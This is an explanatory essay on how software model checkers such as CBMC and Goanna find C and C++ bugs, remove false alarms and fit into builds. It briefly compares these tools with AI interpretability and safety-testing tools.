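# Packaging Model Checkers for C and C++ Programmers, and What It Teaches Makers of AI Interpretability and Safety-Testing Tools

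## How model checkers find errors, and what their users have to understand

A model checker is a program that searches the possible behaviours of another system for one that breaks a stated rule. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson invented the method in the 1980s, and Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis invented it independently. It first did well on computer chips, because a circuit has a finite number of states and a search can in principle visit them all. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) gives Intel as an example. Ordinary software is harder to check because two 32-bit integers alone allow 2⁶⁴ combinations of values. In 2014, Huuck wrote in *Technology Transfer* that the average software engineer still rarely used such tools. Outside research laboratories, defence projects and some avionics, most programmers encountered formal methods only when they were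 built into a compiler or debugger.

Ralf Huuck's group at the Australian research institute NICTA built Goanna, an analyser that runs a model checker over C and C++ code at compile time and prints the results as ordinary warnings. People who make tools for looking inside AI models, or for testing them for dangerous behaviour, now face much the same problem as Huuck's group, because the engineers who need the results don't have a specialist's training in the methods.

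Model checking source code is a form of static analysis, which means finding errors in source code without running it. A test, by contrast, runs the program on chosen inputs and gives information about those inputs only. Static analysis ranges from simple style checks to proofs. A model checker uses an algorithm to search all behaviours of a model for one that violates a stated property. The model may be the program itself, translated into logic, or a much simplified version of it. If the search finds such a behaviour, the checker outputs a counterexample, which is a specific execution that it reports as violating the property.

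### An array of four elements

Take an array `a` of four elements, which C numbers from 0 to 3, and a loop that sets them to zero:

```
int a[4];
for (int i = 0; i <= n; i++)
    a[i] = 0;
```

The input `n` lies between 0 and 4, and the programmer has written `<=` where `<` belongs. Every write stays inside the array if `n` is 3 or less, but when `n` is 4 the loop also writes to `a[4]`, which is past the end of the array and may belong to something else. This is a memory error, and nothing in the C language prevents it. *Do Unit Proofs Work?* (Amusuo, Patil and colleagues, 2025) attributes up to 70% of the high-severity vulnerabilities in C and C++ code to such errors, and traces the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, which hit 8.5 million systems, to an out-of-bounds read.

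Bounded model checking follows executions only to a fixed depth and hands the question to a logic solver. The best-known tool of this kind is CBMC, the C Bounded Model Checker, which Kroening, Schrammel and Tautschnig (2023), in *The C Bounded Model Checker*, describe from the inside. Its first move is to get rid of the loop. The checker replaces the loop with a fixed number of copies of its body, each nested inside the test that guards it, so that what remains runs straight through from top to bottom. Before every write it places an assertion, a condition that must hold when execution arrives there. In this case the condition is that the index is at least 0 and less than 4. Five copies look like this:

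| Copy | Write | Execution gets there when | Inside the array? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `a[0]` | n ≥ 0 | yes |
| 2 | `a[1]` | n ≥ 1 | yes |
| 3 | `a[2]` | n ≥ 2 | yes |
| 4 | `a[3]` | n ≥ 3 | yes |
| 5 | `a[4]` | n ≥ 4 | no |

Suppose the user asks for only four copies. The solver then looks for a permitted `n` that makes one of the first four writes fall outside the array. None exists, because the index in those copies is 0, 1, 2 or 3 whatever `n` is. The formula therefore has no solution, and the checker finds no error.

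A fifth copy of the loop body adds the write to `a[4]`, which breaks its assertion if n is a permitted input (0 ≤ n ≤ 4) and execution gets that far (4 ≤ n). Only n = 4 meets both conditions, so it is the counterexample. Its path is four harmless passes through the loop followed by a fifth that writes outside the array. A programmer can set `n` to 4, step through the loop in a debugger and watch the error happen.

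A SAT solver decides whether a logical formula can be made true. Its variables can only be true or false, so the checker writes `n` in binary. Three bits are enough here, giving n = 4x + 2y + z, where x, y and z are each 0 (false) or 1 (true). "n is at least 4" becomes "x is true". "n is at most 4" becomes two clauses, "x is false or y is false" and "x is false or z is false". The first condition forces x to be true, and the two clauses then force y and z to be false, so n is 100 in binary, or 4. Real formulas are longer but can still be manageable. For a nine-line function that computes an absolute value, Kroening and colleagues show a formula of 221 variables and 203 clauses. Solving it took about four milliseconds.

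The checker has more to encode the further it unrolls a loop. If the loop contains an addition, the checker has to encode a complete 32-bit adder for every copy. An SMT solver handles arithmetic, arrays and similar theories as well as Boolean logic, so the checker can pass it `4 <= n` almost unchanged. ESBMC, a bounded checker that began in 2009 on the same software infrastructure as CBMC, used this approach from the start. Its developers Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) write in *ESBMC* that the aim was to produce smaller formulas that a solver could settle more efficiently.

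### When four copies were too few

The run with four copies found no error, although the program has one. The solver worked correctly, because the user asked only about four passes and the error does not occur in them.

The remedy is one more assertion, called an unwinding assertion, placed after the last copy to check that the loop has finished by then. *Understanding Loop Unwinding*, in the CProver manual that documents CBMC, gives the general pattern. In the array example, `i` equals 4 after four copies, so the loop has finished only if 4 ≤ n is false. The solver looks for a permitted `n` that makes 4 ≤ n true and finds n = 4, so the unwinding assertion fails. This failure shows that the search stopped too early, not that the program has a bug, and the user raises the number of copies to five. The checker now finds the bad write, and the new unwinding assertion (that 5 ≤ n is false) holds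 for every permitted input, so the loop never makes a sixth pass. If the programmer then corrects `<=` to `<`, four copies are enough and both kinds of assertion hold, which proves that the loop never writes outside the array for any `n` from 0 to 4.

A bounded checker can therefore sometimes give an unbounded guarantee. *Function Contracts for Bounded Model Checking of C Programs* (2026) states that ESBMC's result holds without any depth limit if the unwinding assertions pass, and otherwise only up to the chosen depth. Some loops have no useful limit, such as one that waits for network messages until someone switches the machine off. CBMC can still look for bugs in programs with such loops, but a clean run does not prove that there are none.

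The wording of a tool's verdict matters a good deal to users who have never heard of unrolling. According to *Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0* (2024), the verifier CPAchecker reports TRUE only if it has fully unrolled a program's loops. If it finds no error but the loops could go further, it reports UNKNOWN. The tutorial *CBMC as debugging* limits an endless loop to four passes, and CBMC reports VERIFICATION SUCCESSFUL. An unwinding assertion would have shown that the loop could continue, but users had to know that the option existed and switch it on. It has been on by default since version 6.0, along with other standard checks, to provide "a better user experience for a non-expert user", according to the Ubuntu Manpages' *cbmc* entry.

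### False alarms, missed faults and soundness

A checker can be wrong in two ways. A false positive, or false alarm, is a warning about a fault that does not exist. A false negative is a real fault that the tool does not report, as happened in the four-copy run. Soundness is the guarantee that a tool misses no fault of the kind it checks for, as long as its stated assumptions hold. A sound tool can still raise so many false alarms that it is useless.

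The literature is not consistent in its use of "sound" and "complete". Course slides from the University of Washington use "sound" as above and "complete" for a tool without false alarms. The coding-standard wiki of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University swaps the two meanings. Kroening and colleagues use "soundness" differently, for what a checker achieves by raising the bound until an error turns up.

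No tool can avoid both kinds of mistake on all programs and always finish. Lecture slides from the University of Maryland show this by taking an arbitrary program that never writes outside an array and adding an out-of-bounds write as its last step. A perfect bounds checker would report an error if the program reaches that step and no error if it doesn't. It could therefore tell whether any given program halts, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do. The four-element example avoided this problem only because its input and its loop were both limited. Tool makers therefore have to choose which mistakes to accept. The programming-language researcher Bertrand Meyer thinks they have little choice in practice, and his *Soundness and completeness* gives "false alarms kill an analyzer" as the golden rule.

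Bounded checkers can still raise false alarms, even though every finding comes with an execution. Daniel Kroening, who co-wrote CBMC, told Junges in the interview *CBMC* (2025) that the tool supplies the crucial piece for reaching "zero false positives". That is right about the code as the checker models it, but less so about the code as it runs in a product. Suppose that every other part of the program calls the array loop with `n` at 3 or less. The counterexample n = 4 is then logically correct but never occurs, and the developer who receives it will call it a false alarm. Amusuo and colleagues met this regularly. Some of the violations that CBMC reported were not defects, and arose because their set-up had left out parts of the system. In such cases the solver worked correctly, but somebody had described the code's surroundings too loosely.

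### Goanna is a different kind of model checker

Goanna's core does not unroll loops, though someone who has just learned how CBMC works may assume it does, since both tools read C and are called model checkers. *Model Checking Software at Compile Time* (Fehnker, Huuck and colleagues, 2007) describes its method, which starts from the control-flow graph, a map of the order in which a program's statements can execute. Labels on the graph mark points of interest, such as where the code declares, assigns or uses a variable, but leave out the values. The property to check is a formula in temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "until" for describing what may happen along a path. One formula in the paper requires that, after a variable is declared, no path uses it before assigning it.

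In such a graph, a loop is an arrow back to an earlier point. A search can start at the places that use the variable and work backward, marking each point that leads there without an assignment on the way. It stops when a round marks no new points, which must happen because the graph is finite. By then it has covered paths of every length, including any number of trips round the loop, so nobody has to choose a bound.

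Each approach has trouble with code that the other handles well. The CProver manual gives an example of a loop that runs 10,000 times, followed by a failing assertion. With a small unrolling limit, CBMC never gets past the loop, so it never reaches the assertion. On the control-flow graph, the assertion is one arrow away from the loop's test. The array example shows the reverse. A graph without values has no `n` and no count of passes, so a core check of Goanna's kind cannot tell the fifth write from the first. Huuck describes a separate analysis of number ranges that covers buffer overflows. Dropping the values also leaves paths in the graph that the real program can never take. These paths cause false alarms, which Goanna needed further machinery to remove. Huuck calls Goanna a bug detector rather than a verifier and says that both false positives and false negatives are possible.

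CBMC, ESBMC and VARVEL are bounded model checkers. VARVEL, a C checker from the Japanese company NEC, came out of NEC's research on a prototype called F-Soft, which *Efficient SAT-based bounded model checking for software verification* presents. NEC wrote in 2007 that VARVEL turns C code into "a gigantic logical formula" for a SAT engine. ESBMC also offers k-induction, a proof technique that can sometimes extend a result from a fixed depth to all depths.

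### What the specialist brings

Getting a useful result from a bounded checker takes a person who knows how to operate it. Chong, Cook and colleagues, who applied CBMC at Amazon, regard the set-up around the code as the main technical challenge (*Code-Level Model Checking in the Software Development Workflow*, 2020). The specialist contributes four things.

1. A property. The checker can only look for violations of something. Kroening and colleagues ran CBMC on their absolute-value function without naming a property and got VERIFICATION SUCCESSFUL. The log showed why: the tool had generated zero conditions to check. When they switched on the check for arithmetic overflow, the same code failed.

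2. A harness, the code that sets up inputs and calls the thing being checked. For the array it is one line restricting `n` to the range 0 to 4. A real function may need pointers to valid memory and stand-ins for functions whose source is missing. A harness that is too loose yields false alarms, as above, while one that is too tight hides faults: restrict `n` to 3 or less and the array error vanishes. The worst case is a contradictory restriction, such as `n` both above 4 and below 4. No execution satisfies it, so every later check passes. Amusuo and colleagues wrote harnesses for 73 pieces of four embedded operating systems. Writing one took 87 minutes on average and running it took 61 seconds, so nearly all the expense was human, and these were researchers following their own recipe.

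3. Bounds. The same study reintroduced 89 known defects into the code. Its harnesses caught 66, and another eight came to light only after the researchers raised the bounds. Ten more stayed hidden because the checker ran out of memory, which is the price of raising them too far. Even the counting needs care. CBMC's option includes the final test that ends the loop, so the tutorial *Loop unwinding* sets a limit of 11 to cover ten passes, and the five copies of the array loop would need a setting of 6.

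4. A reading of the trace. For the absolute-value function CBMC prints the input −2147483648, then the assignments that follow from it, then the line that fails. The reader still has to know that the largest 32-bit integer is 2147483647, so that the negated value does not fit. After that comes the harder judgement, whether the input could occur in the product or only in the harness. Dantas and colleagues still count the intelligibility of counterexamples among the open problems of 2026.

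Chong and colleagues list three outcomes of a CBMC run: a violation with its trace, a proof, or a solver that runs out of time or memory. In the last case there is no answer, and the specialist has to split the code into smaller parts or limit the size of the inputs.

Packaging a model checker means supplying these things in advance or automating them. A vendor can ship a library of ready-made properties, and a tool can raise its own bound step by step, as CPAchecker does. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* says that the effort in static analysers has shifted "from the user to the analysis designer". The designer has to do this work without knowing the user's program.

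### The corresponding tools for AI models

An interpretability tool is software that shows or measures what happens inside a trained model. Many use a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) to detect a property, such as whether a request is malicious. A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model behaves in a harmful or unwanted way. When there are too many answers for people to read, another AI model, called a judge model, often scores them.

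Makers of the C tools worked to limit false alarms, explain each finding with a concrete failing case, and run their checks in the build pipeline, which automatically compiles and tests software after each change. It is unclear whether these practices still work for testing a trained model, because no language standard defines what counts as an error and the model may answer differently on the next run.

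## How Goanna turned C code into warnings and removed false ones

Goanna's core analysis ignores the values of variables, so some of its warnings depend on paths the program can never take. By 2012, Huuck's group could recognise many of these false warnings and delete them before a programmer saw them.

Junker, Huuck and colleagues, in *SMT-based False Positive Elimination in Static Program Analysis* (2012), work through the whole process on a small function they made up for the purpose. The comments l0 to l8 mark its locations:

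```
void foo() {
    int x, *a;                       // l0
    int *p = malloc(sizeof(int));    // l1
    for (x = 10;                     // l2
         x > 0;                      // l3
         x--) {                      // l7
        a = p;                       // l4
        if (x == 1)                  // l5
            free(p);                 // l6
    }
}                                    // l8
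```

The call to `malloc` reserves memory for one integer and stores its address in the pointer `p`. The loop runs ten times, with `x` going from 10 down to 1. Each pass copies `p` into `a`, and the last pass also calls `free`, which releases the memory. A program that uses memory after freeing it has a use-after-free error, which can crash it or make it vulnerable to attack. Goanna's core analysis reports this error in `foo`, but the warning is false because the loop ends right after the call to `free`.

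### From source code to a labelled graph

Goanna first parses the code into an abstract syntax tree, which breaks each statement into its parts, and then builds the control-flow graph from the tree. The graph of `foo` runs from l0 through l1 and l2 to the loop test at l3. One arrow from l3 leads out of the function to l8, and another leads into the loop body, through l4 to l5. One arrow from l5 goes to the `free` at l6 and on to l7, and another goes directly to l7. An arrow from l7 leads back to l3.

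Goanna then searches the syntax tree for patterns and labels the graph with what it finds. In their 2007 paper, Fehnker and colleagues identify a declaration of `a` by a "declaration" node with the variable `a` below it. Uses need a longer list of patterns because a variable can be used on the right of an assignment, inside an addition and in many other places. When a matching node is too deep in the tree to have its own place in the graph, the label goes on the nearest enclosing statement that has one.

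Goanna gives `foo` three labels for `p`: malloc_p at l1, used_p at l4 and free_p at l6. The labels omit the numbers 10, 0 and 1 and the fact that `x` counts down.

### The formula, symbol by symbol

The rule that the labels must obey comes from a library of templates, each with a gap for the name of a variable. For use-after-free and the variable `p`, the filled-in template is:

AG(malloc_p ⇒ AG(free_p ⇒ ¬EF used_p))

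This is a formula of Computation Tree Logic (CTL), a temporal logic that pairs a letter for paths with a letter for time.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | on every path from here |
| E | on at least one path from here |
| G | at every point of the path, starting with this one |
| F | at some point of the path, now or later |
| ⇒ | if the left side holds, so must the right |
| ¬ | not |

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. EF used_p holds at a location if some path leads from there to a use of `p`, so free_p ⇒ ¬EF used_p means that if this location frees `p`, no use of `p` can follow. The inner AG applies this condition to every location the program can reach from here. Putting malloc_p in front makes the condition apply only once the program has allocated `p`, and the outer AG covers every location where the program does so. As written, the formula would also flag a program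 that frees `p`, allocates it again and then uses it, so a check for real code needs an exception for that case.

The model checker finds the locations where EF used_p holds by working backward from l4, the only location labeled used_p. It adds l3 first, then l2 and l7, then l1, l5 and l6, and then l0, after which it finds no new locations. Some path therefore leads to a use of `p` from every location except the exit, l8, and this includes l6, where the program frees `p`. The inner condition fails at l6, and because the program can reach l6 from the `malloc` at l1, the whole formula fails.

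The checker returns a path that shows the failure: l0, l1, l2, l3, l4, l5, l6, l7, l3, l4. On this path the program allocates the memory, enters the loop, frees the memory on the first pass and uses it again on the second.

Programmers see a warning and a list of line numbers instead of the formula and the graph. In an example from the 2007 paper, a function declares `a` in line 2, assigns it a value only in line 9, inside an `if`, and reads it in line 11. The prototype printed "Warning: Variable 'a' might be uninitialized" with the line numbers 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 11. From these numbers, a programmer can see that the path skips the assignment in line 9.

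Fehnker's 2010 slides, *Goanna Static Analysis Tool at SATE*, introduce the method with two questions, "What happens?" for the patterns and "When does it happen?" for the formula. New checks are easy to write because the patterns and formula are separate from the search. In the 2007 prototype, the formula usually took one or two lines and each pattern query about five. The developers also had a simple way to control false alarms, because some checks came in two versions that differed only in whether the formula used A (all paths) or E (some path). The strict version warned only if every path left a variable without a value, and it typically gave no false alarms. The relaxed version warned if any path did, so it caught more errors but also reported impossible paths.

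Checking is slow mainly because there are so many formulas. A check for uninitialised pointers needs one formula for each pointer variable, and Huuck reports that several thousand formulas for a single file are not unusual. The graphs are small, mostly with a few hundred or a few thousand locations. The group began with an existing model checker, NuSMV, which seemed to start from scratch on each formula. They replaced it with their own, which reuses results for the parts that formulas share. About 60% of its look-ups found a stored answer, and in some cases it ran 500 times faster than NuSMV.

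### Testing the path with a solver

The path through `foo` frees the memory on the first pass, when `x` is 10, although the code frees it only when `x` is 1. To detect this, Goanna turns the path back into a small program without branches. Each decision along the way becomes an assertion that must hold for execution to continue on the path:

```
x = 10; assert(x > 0); a = p; assert(x == 1); free(p);
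```

It then works backward to find the weakest precondition, which is the least that must be true at the start for the whole sequence to run. Just before `assert(x == 1)`, `x` must equal 1. The assignment to `a` doesn't affect this. Before `assert(x > 0)`, `x` must equal 1 and be greater than 0. The statement `x = 10` replaces `x` with 10, so the condition becomes that 10 equals 1 and 10 is greater than 0, which no starting state satisfies. An SMT solver (the group used Microsoft's Z3) finds that the formula has no solution, so the path is infeasible and no longer supports the warning.

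Real C code needs more than this, because two pointers may refer to the same memory, and a write through one changes what the program reads through the other. Junker and colleagues model memory as a set of arrays, one for each basic data type, so that an integer and a pointer never overlap. To simplify function calls, they assume that a called function changes only memory that the caller explicitly passes to it by pointer. This assumption can hide a real fault. Suppose `x` were a global variable and the loop, straight after the `free`, called a function that set `x` back to 10. The loop would then run again and use the freed memory. But the solver would still treat `x` as 1 after the call and rule out another pass, so Goanna would delete a correct warning.

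### Excluding every path with the same flaw

A model checker returns one counterexample at a time, so after Goanna rules out one path, others may still violate the same formula. If Goanna excluded only the path it had just refuted, it could keep checking for a very long time, because a loop in the graph creates infinitely many paths.

The solver can also return an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the conditions that already contradict each other. For `foo`, the core contains `x = 10` and `x == 1` but not the test `x > 0`. Goanna traces these two conditions back to the graph and gets the stretch l2, l3, l4, l5, l6. Every path that contains this stretch is infeasible, regardless of how the program reached l2 or what it would do after l6. Shorter stretches exclude more paths, so Goanna tries to shrink the core. Finding all the smallest cores can take exponentially many solver calls, so it uses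 a heuristic to pick candidates and minimises only those.

Goanna then builds an observer automaton, a small machine that runs alongside the graph and tracks how much of the forbidden stretch the current path has completed. The stretch has four arrows, so the observer has five states, from none completed to all four. An arrow that continues the stretch moves the observer one state forward. Any other arrow sends it back to the start, unless that arrow is the first in the stretch. Once the path has completed all four arrows, the observer stays in its final state, called Infeasible. Goanna runs the model checker again with the original graph, the observer and an extra rule that the observer must never reach Infeasible.

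In the second round, the checker can no longer choose a path that frees the memory on the first pass through the loop. It can still choose one that skips the `free` on the first pass, executes it on the second, and uses `p` on the third. The solver refutes this path too, because once `x == 1` has held, `x--` makes `x` 0 and the test `x > 0` ends the loop. This contradiction comes from a different stretch of the path, l5, l6, l7, l3, l4, which gives a second observer. The table follows both observers along the path from l2 onward. The "first-pass" observer excludes paths that execute the `free` on the first pass, and the "re-entry" observer excludes paths that make another pass after the `free`.

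| Arrow | First-pass observer | Re-entry observer |
|---|---|---|
| l2 → l3 | 1 of 4 | 0 |
| l3 → l4 | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| l4 → l5 | 3 of 4 | 0 |
| l5 → l7 (skips the `free`) | 0 | 0 |
| l7 → l3 | 0 | 0 |
| l3 → l4 | 0 | 0 |
| l4 → l5 | 0 | 0 |
| l5 → l6 (frees `p`) | 0 | 1 of 4 |
| l6 → l7 | 0 | 2 of 4 |
| l7 → l3 | 0 | 3 of 4 |
| l3 → l4 (uses `p`) | 0 | 4 of 4: infeasible |

With both observers in place the third run finds no violation, and Goanna prints no warning for `foo`.

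The number of rounds depends on which contradiction the solver picks. The path in the table contains another one, because `x` is 9 on the second pass and so `x == 1` fails there too. An observer built from that contradiction would cover the eight arrows from l2 to l6 and exclude only a `free` on the second pass. The checker would then try the third pass, then the fourth, and would need ten observers in all. The re-entry observer would have been enough on its own, because every path from the `free` to a later use of `p` passes through the stretch it covers. Junker and colleagues stop after 20 rounds. If the loop in `foo` started at 50 and the solver kept picking contradictions that each excluded only one pass, Goanna would reach that limit and print the false warning. They concede that the number of observers can grow exponentially with the number of branches, but found that the process mostly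 ended after two or three rounds.

Fehnker, Huuck and Seefried, in *Counterexample Guided Path Reduction for Static Program Analysis* (2010), had already built such a loop without an SMT solver. They tracked only the range of each variable, so `x = 10` and `x == 1` conflict because the ranges 10 to 10 and 1 to 1 do not overlap. On `foo`, their method found both contradictions in the first path. They tested it on five small programs, each in a correct and a faulty version. Goanna judged nine of the ten versions correctly, and a commercial analyser judged seven correctly. Goanna's one mistake was a false alarm on a program whose safety depends on two counters always being equal, which ranges cannot express. An SMT solver can track such a relation along a path.

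The loop stops when the model checker finds no more violations or when the solver fails to refute a path. In the second case, Goanna warns the programmer. The fault may be real, or the warning may be false because the solver's representation of C lacks the fact that would rule out the path.

### How many warnings the loop removed

Junker and colleagues tried the method on two open-source programs, the network traffic analyser Wireshark and the mail server Dovecot. They counted only path-dependent warnings that removing infeasible paths could affect.

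| | Wireshark 1.2.9 | Dovecot 2.0 beta 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 1,368,222 | 167,943 |
| Relevant warnings before | 98 | 75 |
| Removed | 48 (49.0%) | 38 (50.6%) |
| Removed warnings that were false | 48 | 38 |
| Total running time | 8,815 s | 1,025 s |
| Share of time in the refinement loop | 15% | 29.5% |

Goanna's developers inspected all 86 removed warnings by hand and found that every one was false. This result matters most for a filter, because one that deletes real faults is worse than none. The evidence is limited, though, because the developers were checking their own tool and tested it on only two programs.

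The loop removed 49% and 50.6% of the warnings, but the share of false positives it caught depends on how many of the remaining 50 and 37 warnings were also false. Junker and colleagues examined those too, and mention "several remaining false positives" without giving a number. The loop caught 83% of the false positives in Wireshark (48 of 58) if 10 of the 50 remaining warnings were false, but 55% (48 of 88) if 40 were. Their conclusion that the method "reduces almost all relevant false positives" may be true, but the published figures can't confirm it. The figures do show that at least about half of the relevant warnings were false before refinement.

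Repeated model checking took over 86% of the extra time spent in the loop for both programs, and the solver took about 10% to 12%. For Wireshark, which has more than a million lines of code, the whole loop took 22 minutes. That is little time to spend if it saves someone from investigating 48 faults that do not exist.

Goanna's customers may not have benefited from the SMT loop, which Huuck (2013), in *Formal Verification, Engineering and Business Value*, places in Goanna's "academic version". He says the group also put substantial work into reducing false alarms with heuristics that match common programming habits, but he gives no measurements for these.

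### The same check in Clang

Programmers did get a solver check of this kind in Clang, a widely used open-source compiler for C and C++. Its Static Analyzer follows the paths through a function one by one and collects the conditions along each. A fast built-in solver then decides whether the conditions can hold together. This solver works with ranges of numbers and drops any expression that is too complicated for it, including those that manipulate single bits. Gadelha, Steffinlongo and colleagues (2018), in *SMT-Based Refutation of Spurious Bug Reports in the Clang Static Analyzer*, give an example:

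```
unsigned int *z = 0;
if ((a & 1) && ((a & 1) ^ 1))
    return *z;
```

The pointer `z` is null, so reading through it would normally crash the program. But the first half of the condition requires the last bit of `a` to be 1 and the second half requires it to be 0, so the analyser warned about a faulty line that the program never reaches.

Replacing the built-in solver with an SMT solver throughout was possible, but could make the analysis up to 20 times slower. Gadelha and colleagues kept the fast solver for the search and used an SMT solver only to check the resulting reports. The check goes back along the path in each report, collects the conditions and drops the report if they contradict each other. It needs no observers, since Clang's analyser already goes through the paths individually. Some detectors for AI models also have two stages, a first that takes little compute and a second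 that takes more.

On twelve open-source projects, the check refuted 89 of 1,270 reports, about 7%. All 89 were false, and the five SMT solvers tested agreed on every one. The check refuted 51 of 557 reports for XNU, the core of Apple's operating systems, 15 of 83 for the database SQLite, and none for four projects. Total running time fell by almost 4%, because the analyser writes a web page for every report and now had fewer to write. In the four projects where the check removed nothing, it added about 1.2% to the running time. The version that uses the Z3 solver became part of Clang 7, where users have to switch it on.

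The percentage is 7% for Clang and about half for Goanna for two reasons. Gadelha and colleagues counted every report, while Junker and colleagues counted only those that the loop could affect. Goanna's graph also contains no values, so even a contradiction as simple as the one between `x = 10` and `x == 1` reaches the solver. Clang's built-in solver catches such simple contradictions during the search, leaving only the harder ones.

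Gadelha and colleagues say that in their experience about half of the reports on large systems are false. If that held for these twelve projects, the check caught roughly one in seven of the false reports. Many of those it missed come from calls to functions in other source files. The analyser skips these calls and treats their results as unknown, so the solver cannot find contradictions that depend on them. Junker and colleagues also cite missing information about function calls as a reason false positives remained in Goanna's results.

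### What outside reviewers made of Goanna's warnings

In 2010 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited tool makers to run their analysers on the same set of open-source programs. Its researchers then reviewed a sample of the warnings. Red Lizard Software, which sold Goanna, took part for the first time. Bradley, Fehnker and colleagues describe the entry in *Goanna Static Analysis at the NIST Static Analysis Tool Exposition*. Of Goanna's more than one hundred checks, the company ran the 55 that were on by default, which covered errors that any programmer ought to fix. It left out checks on style and checks that warn even when a bug is unlikely.

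| Program | Warnings |
|---|---|
| Dovecot | 180 |
| Wireshark 1.2.0 / 1.2.9 | 534 / 532 |
| Chrome 5.0.375.54 / 5.0.375.70 | 1,079 / 1,173 |

The company used a prototype with the SMT solver for Dovecot and Wireshark, and the standard version for the browser Chrome. The 98 relevant warnings for Wireshark in the 2012 experiment were a small part of what Goanna reported on that program. More than half of the 532 warnings (282) were of a single type, "Comparison never holds".

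In Dovecot, one of these seemingly trivial warnings exposed a real mistake. Error-handling code was meant to run if a certain function returned a negative number, but that function could only return 0 or 1. Someone had changed it to return 0 instead of −1 on failure and had missed this one test, so the program no longer detected the failure. In Wireshark 1.2.0, two null-pointer warnings came from the same faulty macro. The developers had corrected it by version 1.2.9, and both warnings disappeared.

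NIST's researchers judged 30 of the Dovecot warnings from each tool. Okun, Delaitre and Black (2011), in *Report on the Third Static Analysis Tool Exposition (SATE 2010)*, describe the procedure but give no score for Goanna or any other tool. They say the sample was too small for such counts and warn readers not to use the analysis to rate tools. The sample was also deliberately uneven. The researchers picked one warning at random from each class in the four more severe grades, then filled the remaining places with more from the severe classes, so a false-alarm rate for those 30 would not have applied to all 180.

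Bradley and colleagues wrote that interim results put Goanna "at least on par with the other leading tools" in its ratio of useful to useless warnings. This is the vendor's own reading, made before the final results. Their list of what had caused the false positives is more informative, because the Dovecot warnings came from the prototype, and these false positives had got past the solver:

- special cases that a check had overlooked
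- information in the code that a check did not use
- gaps in Goanna's model of what C statements do
- facts about loops that are hard to prove
- custom assertions, a project's own functions for stopping the program when something is wrong

The company dealt with the first two by improving the checks. Users could have added notes to their code to explain custom assertions to the tool, but Bradley and colleagues found that users were reluctant to change code just for the analysis.

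The NIST researchers had trouble deciding what counts as a false positive. In earlier rounds they had marked every warning on an infeasible path as false. They stopped in 2010, partly because checking whether a path was feasible could take too long, and partly because a later change may make unreachable bad code reachable. They now sorted warnings into five categories: true security weakness, true quality weakness, true but insignificant, unknown, and false. If a function would write outside an array when given a bad argument, but the program always calls it with safe ones, that could count as a quality weakness. The false alarm in `foo` would still be false, since the contradiction is plain within the function. But a filter that removes every provably infeasible path will also remove some warnings that a careful reviewer would want to keep.

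### Why the makers gave up soundness

Huuck uses function pointers to explain why the group did not make Goanna sound. A function pointer is a variable that holds the address of a function, and a call through it runs whichever function is stored there at that moment. Take these two lines:

```
handler(p);
*p = 1;
```

If `handler` is a function pointer, the analyser may be unable to tell which function runs. Suppose thirty functions in the program fit, and one of them frees its argument. A sound tool has to allow for that function and warn about the second line, even if the program never stores that function in `handler`. If the tool cannot identify all the candidates, it has to assume that the call may have changed almost anything and treat every later use of a pointer as suspect. Large C programs use function pointers all the time, so the few real faults would be hard to find among the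 warnings, which Huuck calls "unacceptable noise".

Huuck also considers keeping the analysis sound by accepting only part of the language. Astrée, an analyser for safety-critical embedded software, does this by excluding programs that allocate memory as they run or have functions that call themselves. Huuck regards such limits as often unrealistic in industry, where a tool has to analyse code as it is already written. Goanna was instead allowed to miss some faults, as were other commercial analysers. Its model of a program includes impossible paths and leaves out some real effects, so it isn't a safe approximation in either direction.

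The NIST exercise gives some idea of what this approach can miss. Its organisers had located 33 publicly known vulnerabilities in the older versions of Wireshark and Chrome. The only tool they found with matching warnings was an experimental program that its author had trained on those same cases. They caution that their matching procedure may have overlooked some matches, and several of the vulnerabilities were design errors that analysers of this type could not be expected to find.

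Others were ordinary coding mistakes. In Wireshark, a `<=` that should have been `<` let the program read one element too far in an array. One function filled the array and another read it, and Wireshark called both through a table of function pointers. Okun and colleagues thought tools of this class should have been able to report the mistake. Another was an endless loop that the programmers had built from jump statements spread over some 2,000 lines. Fehnker asks in his slides whether finding such a loop is worth the resources, or whether it is better to advise people to write a proper one.

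The choice was still reasonable for a tool that programmers can ignore, because even a sound analyser prevents no faults if they don't read its warnings.

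## How Goanna was fitted into builds and editors, and sold

A bug finder is no use to a programmer who never gets it running. Huuck lists four rules that the group followed to avoid this:

1. People outside formal methods should have to learn little or nothing.
2. The tool should fit the way its users already work, so that they keep doing the same steps in the same order.
3. The analysis should take about as long as existing steps do, which in C and C++ development usually means about as long as compiling.
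4. The tool should give its users information, or a degree of reliability, that they did not have before.

Huuck calls the fourth rule the most important, but much of the engineering went into the other three. The group's first prototype was a proof of concept that took a program in the gcc compiler's internal format, translated it into the input language of the model checker NuSMV, ran NuSMV and read its text output. Early industrial users soon ran into problems with it.

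### Reading every customer's C

The first problem was the parser. Gcc's internal format was poorly documented and changed from version to version. LLVM, the compiler project that Clang belongs to, had a cleaner interface but was still immature. Instead of gcc, many industrial projects used compilers from Microsoft, ARM, IAR and others, each with its own extensions and interpretation of the language. For instance, an embedded compiler may have an extra keyword for functions that respond to hardware signals, and a parser that doesn't support the keyword can fail before the analysis begins.

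Huuck's group switched to a commercial front end from the Edison Design Group (EDG), which supports many of these dialects. But the analysis still has to model what each parsed construct does.

### Recording the build

An analyser also needs the options that the build passes to the compiler. Suppose a project contains these lines:

```
#ifdef SMALL_DEVICE
char name[16];
#else
char name[64];
#endif
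```

The build for a small device runs `gcc -DSMALL_DEVICE -Iinclude -c user.c`. The `-DSMALL_DEVICE` option selects the 16-element array. Without it, an analyser checks the 64-element array instead and misses the out-of-bounds write to `name[20]`. The `-Iinclude` option names the folder that holds the project's header files, which the analyser may need to parse `user.c`.

*High Performance Static Analysis for Industry* (Bradley, Cassez and colleagues, 2012) reports that users of early analysers had to enter the location of header files and set up compiler configurations by hand. With Goanna Central, the command-line version of Goanna, a developer could instead call `goannacc` in place of the compiler `gcc`, and the tool took the options from the rest of the command line.

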